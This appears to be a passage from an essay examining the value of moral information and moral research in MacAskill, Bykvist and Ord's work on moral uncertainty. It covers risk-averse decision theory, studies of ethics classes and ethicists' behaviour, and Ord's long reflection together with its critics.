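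The foundation leader's position is also odd. On the model with 90% reliability, she expects only a 10.8% chance that the philosophers will side with the hens. Yet MacAskill and colleagues remark that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. If she has heard this, she may well put the chance far higher. She must then either think philosophers less than 90% reliable or raise her credence in hens before she reads the literature, because she should already have taken into account any finding she can foresee. The literature is then worth paying for only where it might surprise her.

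### Doubts about how to weigh risk

On the book's formula, the value of moral information can be zero but never negative, since a rational person can always ignore it. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good proved the equivalent result for factual information, that someone who is certain to maximize expected utility never does worse in expectation by accepting free evidence. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows that this guarantee can fail for a person who is unsure whether maximizing expected utility is right.

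His example is Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or stake it on a fair coin toss that yields 96 for heads and nothing for tails. On expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. But Lara Buchak and others argue that it can be rational to be averse to risk. On one version of Buchak's theory, Rita should multiply a possible gain by the square of its probability, which makes the gamble worth a quarter of 96, or 24, so she should keep the sticker. She has a credence of 50% in each theory, and an oracle offers to tell her, for free, which one is correct.

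| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average | Average, with each theory judging only the case in which it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking the oracle gives Rita a one in four chance of ending up with 96, a one in four chance of ending up with nothing, and a one in two chance of keeping her 32. According to both expected utility theory and the risk-averse theory, that mixture is worth less than the plain gamble. So if Rita maximizes expected choiceworthiness by averaging the theories' values, she should turn down the oracle's answer even though it is free.

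Russell considers a repair in which Rita consults each theory only about the case where it is correct, since expected utility theory is a poor guide to what she should do if it is false. If expected utility theory is correct, the oracle will lead her to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the oracle will lead her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so on this approach she should ask the oracle.

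The repair has a drawback, because it can require people to turn down free information. Rico, who has the same doubts as Rita, can have 23 for certain or take a gamble on two coin tosses. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also yields 23, however the coins land. If the risk-averse theory is correct, it yields 96 for two heads, nothing for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. The gamble is worth only 22 on the risk-averse theory and ties with the certain 23 on expected utility theory, so Rico should refuse it. But suppose he may look at the first coin for free before he decides. On the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 24 if he sees heads and 32 if he sees tails, so he would take it either way. He can foresee that looking would lead him to take a gamble he now thinks he should refuse, so he should decline to look.

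A person who gives any credence to risk aversion and always wants to know which decision theory is correct will therefore sometimes have to avoid knowing the facts. Russell calls this conflict "quite puzzling" and doesn't say which principle we should give up.

This bears on chapter 9's assumption that one should maximize expected choiceworthiness, with no aversion to risk. Russell notes that his argument leaves open whether it is always worth learning how valuable outcomes are, which is all that the foundation leader wants to know. As long as she is certain that she should be neutral about risk, her calculation stands. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are open to a risk-averse rule, which could greatly lower the price worth paying for moral information. If she squared her probabilities, as Rita's second theory requires, a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million QALYs would count for 370 QALYs instead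 of 37,000. The most she should pay for a perfect answer would drop from $3.7 million to $37,000. Squaring is a strong form of risk aversion, and a milder form would lower the price by less.

*Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, looks for a general test of when it is safe to accept free information, including information about how to weigh risks. Harris assumes only that nobody should value a gamble above its best outcome or below its worst. Information then cannot have negative value if, whatever the finding, the person's best option afterwards will look at least as good to her as her best option does now. If some finding would make it look worse, there are ways of weighing risk, within the same limits, on which she should refuse the information. For example, she might learn that a more pessimistic decision theory is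 correct, one that lowers the value of all her options but leaves their order unchanged. She would then make the same choice but value it less. It is debatable whether this is a real loss, since finding out that her prospects are poorer than she thought does not make them poorer.

Harris also disputes the book's claim that moral information becomes extremely valuable when the stakes are extremely high. If information can have negative value, higher stakes can make that value more negative. This is a fair correction for people who are unsure how to weigh risk, but it does not apply to the foundation example. Harris sets aside information about what is valuable, and the foundation leader's inquiry would pass the test anyway, because a verdict against hens would leave the nets as good as they were and a verdict for hens would reveal a better option. Jonny's forecast fails the test, because news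 of rain reduces his best prospect from $15 to nothing. The forecast is still worth $5 to him because he is certain that he should maximize expected value.

### Refining one's values

So far the person has had a fixed list of options and theories, and learning has only changed her credences. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model a kind of reflection that changes the options themselves. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange they have found. Dividing it looks like a loss for each until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

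London and Mohseni's theorem concerns someone who takes the option she currently likes best and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. Suppose she values the option at 10, then realizes on reflection that one version is worth 14 and the other 6, and that she would have been equally likely to end up with either. She can now choose the version worth 14 instead of settling for the average. London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection always has a strictly positive expected value if four conditions hold. Her present valuation must equal the average of the valuations she might reach by reflecting, so she can't already expect the option to look better or worse on closer inspection. She must also think it possible that the two versions will differ in value, each version must have a nonzero probability, and reflection must be free. The proof takes only a few lines, because the larger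 of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average that gives some weight to both.

This way of learning differs from the one in chapter 9. London and Mohseni contrast it with the view of Isaac Levi, who treated inquiry into one's values as a search for the right weights to give a fixed set of them. In London and Mohseni's model, no moral theory needs to gain or lose credence. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might never learn how to weigh the two, but she might notice a way of telling the truth that is also the kindest thing she could do, and then she would not need the weights. This difference also explains why London and Mohseni can promise a gain where MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cannot. Learning more about the hens is worth nothing to the foundation leader if it would not change her grant, but splitting her favourite option into two versions changes what she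 does whenever one turns out better than the other.

But the gain comes from being able to choose between the versions. If the arborist and the baker could not separate the seeds from the rind, knowing who wanted which would not help them. The theorem also does not show that it is worthwhile to find out which moral theory is true. The foundation leader might discover that she cares more about some benefits of malaria nets than about others, and direct her grant accordingly, without learning anything about hens.

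A strictly positive gain can still be tiny. London and Mohseni account for this by assuming that each round of reflection has a fixed cost and a smaller expected gain than the last. A person should then keep reflecting as long as the next round's expected gain covers its cost, and should not start if the first round's expected gain is less than its cost.

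## Should moral study come first, and should major decisions wait for it?

Moral inquiry often takes time rather than money. In chapter 9, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe another character named Sophie, a bright student from a poor British family who is choosing a career. As an aid worker, she would save 100 lives in developing countries. As a lawyer, she would save nobody but could improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, with each improvement counting as 0.3 of a life saved. She is certain of consequentialism. She has 95% credence that benefits to her family matter 100 times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% credence that the two matter equally.

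MacAskill and colleagues hold the value of helping her family constant across the two views. Saving a stranger is therefore worth 1 unit on the partial view and 100 on the impartial one. Law is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660 units on either view. Aid work has an expected value of (0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × 10,000) = 595, so as things stand she should go into law. If she discovered that the impartial view was true, she would switch to aid work and gain 9,340 units, and a 5% chance of that makes perfect information worth 467 units. Law produces 16.5 units a year over forty years, so the information is worth about 28 extra years of legal work. If she has only forty years, she should be willing to spend 467/(660 + 467) = 41.4% of them, or over sixteen years, studying ethics before she starts work.

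MacAskill and colleagues are not telling students to study ethics for sixteen years. That is the most that a certain answer could be worth to a student, and she might learn most of what she needs in a few years. Study also takes years off the end of a career, when people tend to have the most influence, and it can rule out some careers altogether. So they suggest that she think of the limit as 41.4% of her future impact, which may mean fewer than sixteen years. They still think that moral study is worth more than most people expect. If it led someone to do ten times as much good, they argue, it would be worth half her working life, even if 80% of her impact would normally have come in the second half. This assumes that the tenfold gain is certain. If it is only possible, and she would otherwise do as much good as before, its probability must be at least four in nine.

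The sixteen-year figure also depends on which value stays fixed. Sophie could instead hold the value of helping strangers constant, so that the impartial view lowers the value of helping her family to the same level. MacAskill and colleagues do not calculate the result for this case, but it can be calculated from their numbers.

| | Partial view (credence 0.95) | Impartial view (0.05), family's value fixed | Impartial view (0.05), strangers' value fixed |
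|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 660 | 660 | 6.6 |
| Aid work | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

When strangers' value is fixed, discovering that the impartial view is true would gain Sophie only 93.4 units, so perfect information is worth 4.67 units, a hundredth of the earlier figure. She should give up about 0.7% of her career for it, or between three and four months. Under the same kind of reliability test used for the foundation leader, fallible study would have to be right more than 99% of the time before it could change her choice, compared with about 53% when her family's value is fixed.

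The right scale for her depends on why she favours her family. If she thinks that family ties add weight to the ordinary value of a life, giving up that belief shouldn't change how much she values strangers' lives, and she should be willing to give up a few months. The sixteen-year figure fits someone who comes to think that she had been undervaluing strangers. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate the scale that gives this figure. If she split her 5% credence equally between the two versions of the impartial view, she should still be willing to give up nearly eleven years, because the version with higher stakes accounts for most of the sum.

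### The case for moral research

In their conclusion, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord go much further, calling normative research "one of the most important moral priorities of our time". They argue that every past generation committed terrible wrongs partly because of false moral views, so it would be very surprising if ours were the first to get morality even broadly right. Better moral views would also multiply the value of whatever else a society achieves.

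They add that the world spends very little on working out what we ought to do. They think that less than 0.05% of the annual world product of about $127 trillion, or roughly $60 billion, goes directly towards it. They base this upper bound on Britain, where the government spent about £300 million of its £772 billion budget, or 0.04%, on research in the humanities and the economic and social sciences, and most such research is empirical.

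MacAskill and colleagues accept that the median moral philosopher may have an impact close to zero, but they think the average is very high because of a few people. Locke influenced the American Revolution, Mill the campaign for women's suffrage, Marx the rise of socialism and communism, and Singer the animal rights movement.

This is good evidence that philosophers can have influence, but much weaker evidence that more philosophy makes the world better. Marx is on the list, and few people would count everything done in his name as moral progress. A high average is also a poor guide to what the next philosopher would add if a few exceptional people account for most of it and would have written their books anyway. Low spending is a reason to spend more only if more money would produce more insight.

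### Whether people respond to moral arguments

Tarsney worries that people who change their minds may just be overreacting to new arguments, and this worry applies to societies as well as individuals. MacAskill and colleagues reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo all make people resist changing their moral views. They also say that anyone who studies moral philosophy meets a larger range of arguments than she otherwise would. But more arguments help only if she weighs them well, and Tarsney's worry is that she may not.

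There is better evidence on a narrower question, whether people behave differently after studying ethics. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a short video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, covering the weeks before and after the class. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat ethics and stayed at 52% in the control group. The effect showed no sign of fading over the two months of data, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*.

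In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. They also showed half of the students footage from factory farms. In a summary of the study, Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, reports that the students thought worse of factory farming afterwards, pledged to eat more plant-based food, and bought less meat in the dining halls.

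It is less clear that the arguments were responsible. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the first class would have no effect. In the Scientific American article *Ethics Lesson May Hold Outside the Classroom*, he suggests that the video may have had an emotional impact and that rational argument probably mattered least. Cokelet and Singer think reason may have played a bigger role.

Professional ethicists are a harder test, since they have studied the arguments for years. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight issues, including voting, charitable giving and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, including eating meat, but there was no issue on which they behaved significantly better than both other groups.

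Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013) reports that 19% of professors outside philosophy thought eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of philosophers outside ethics and a larger share of ethicists. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, as did 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust add that ethicists were no more or less likely than other professors to live by the views they expressed.

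The two sets of results are compatible, since Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because students' views on it are unstable, and professors may have more settled habits. But both sets of results show only whether people respond to moral arguments, not whether the arguments are right. An equally persuasive class in favour of eating beef might have increased beef sales, and chapter 8 contains an argument that such a class could use.

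The ethicists' behaviour still matters for the value of moral information, because the formula assumes that people act on what they learn. If Sophie would follow a verdict in favour of aid work only half the time, a perfect answer would be worth half as much to her, and her sixteen years would fall to about ten and a half.

### Why irreversible choices are different

Chapters 8 and 9 and the conclusion put a value on moral information, but they do not argue that people should generally postpone big decisions. MacAskill and Ord have argued for something like that about irreversible choices, in work that Bykvist did not co-write.

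As an invented example, suppose a council can drain a peat bog for farmland. Draining it is worth 10 if wild places have no value in themselves and −20 if they do, and the council has 25% credence that they do. Leaving the bog alone is worth 0. Draining it now has an expected value of (0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × −20) = 2.5, which is better than leaving it alone forever. But if the council waits until it knows whether wild places have value in themselves, it will drain the bog only if they don't, and the expected value rises to 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses less than 5 in value.

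If the council could restore a drained bog quickly and cheaply, it would gain almost nothing by waiting, because it could drain the bog now and restore it later if draining proved to be a mistake. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". This benefit disappears if the council learns nothing while it waits, and losing something valuable in the meantime can outweigh it.

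### The long reflection

Ord applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). He wants humanity first to reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low and stable level, then to work out which kind of future would be best, and only then to try to achieve it. He calls the second stage the long reflection. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on the idea, quotes his guess that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this reflection before any major irreversible change. MacAskill has talked of ten thousand years and even a million.

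Such a wait seems to lose little of humanity's potential. Galaxies are moving beyond our reach as the universe expands, but Ord estimates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of that potential. Waiting ten thousand years would lose one part in 500,000, so reflection would be worth it if it improved the expected value of the future by more than that. This calculation leaves out the danger of waiting. If each year added a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, a thousand years would lose almost a tenth of the future's expected value, which shows why Ord wants humanity to reach safety first.

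MacAskill's recent work gives more reason to care about getting values right, but also more reason to doubt that thinking will be enough. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and that a single moral error could forfeit much of it. They argue against relying on society to converge on the right values, and look instead to trade and compromise between people who still disagree.

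In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society should first aim for a halfway stage from which it could reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He thinks superintelligent AI will change the world too quickly for people to get by without a plan. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only way to affect the long-term future, because values, institutions and distributions of power can also become locked in. This casts some doubt on Ord's order of events, since a society that concentrated on safety first might find its values already fixed before it began to reflect.

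An obvious objection is that people go without help during the wait. On the book's own figures, if Sophie studied for sixteen and a half years and then went into aid work, she would save about 59 people instead of 100. She would much more likely end up in law after all, and her relatives would have lost 41% of her help for nothing. The formula subtracts these losses, which is enough for a consequentialist like her, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that people in urgent need have a claim to be helped now, whatever the later benefits to others. Ord can reply that he wants to delay only bold and potentially irreversible actions, which do not include handing out malaria nets.

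Waiting is also a choice, and its value differs between moral theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two plans for the future. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a pleasant but unambitious utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every theory, the cautious plan wins easily. If one equalizes the theories' variance, the plans come out close, and if one compares the theories in pairs, the bold plan is far better. So caution is not a neutral position for someone who is still deciding how to compare theories. But waiting, when it works, leaves more options open for whichever theory she ends up believing.

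Reflection might not bring agreement, and Ord himself allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes. *Reading List Preview* also raises the worry that people who enjoy reflecting might lose sympathy with those who don't, and that without some prior moral knowledge nobody could tell moral progress from mere change. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic. It argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, and that fixing such flaws would itself take a long process that might fail.

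If disagreement persists, Ord's fallback is the best available compromise between the remaining views, which might mean dividing the galaxies between them. London and Mohseni offer some formal support for this. They prove that in a standard bargaining model, when the parties refine their values, all of them are better off in expectation, as the arborist and the baker were with their orange. But the model covers people who become clearer about commitments they already have, not a society whose values change so much over ten thousand years that its founders would have rejected them.

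The economist Robin Hanson also thinks the plan is unworkable. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that many small, correlated choices routinely add up to practically irreversible changes within a few decades, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. He adds that people would get used to a static world, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the real disagreement is about values, because Hanson has no strong wish to make the future good by present human standards. That may explain why these drawbacks bother him more than they bother Ord, but it does not reduce them.

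Ord favours only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Those rules might prevent a nuclear war, but they would not stop the gradual changes that Hanson describes. *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, adds that making humanity safe would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and space colonization, the same decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform.

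These objections seriously weaken the case for a separate era of reflection, but they count much less against postponing a particular irreversible choice. One of Ord's own examples is the genetic redesign of human beings. Countries could agree to postpone that without halting everything else, although they would still have to settle who decides when the wait ends.
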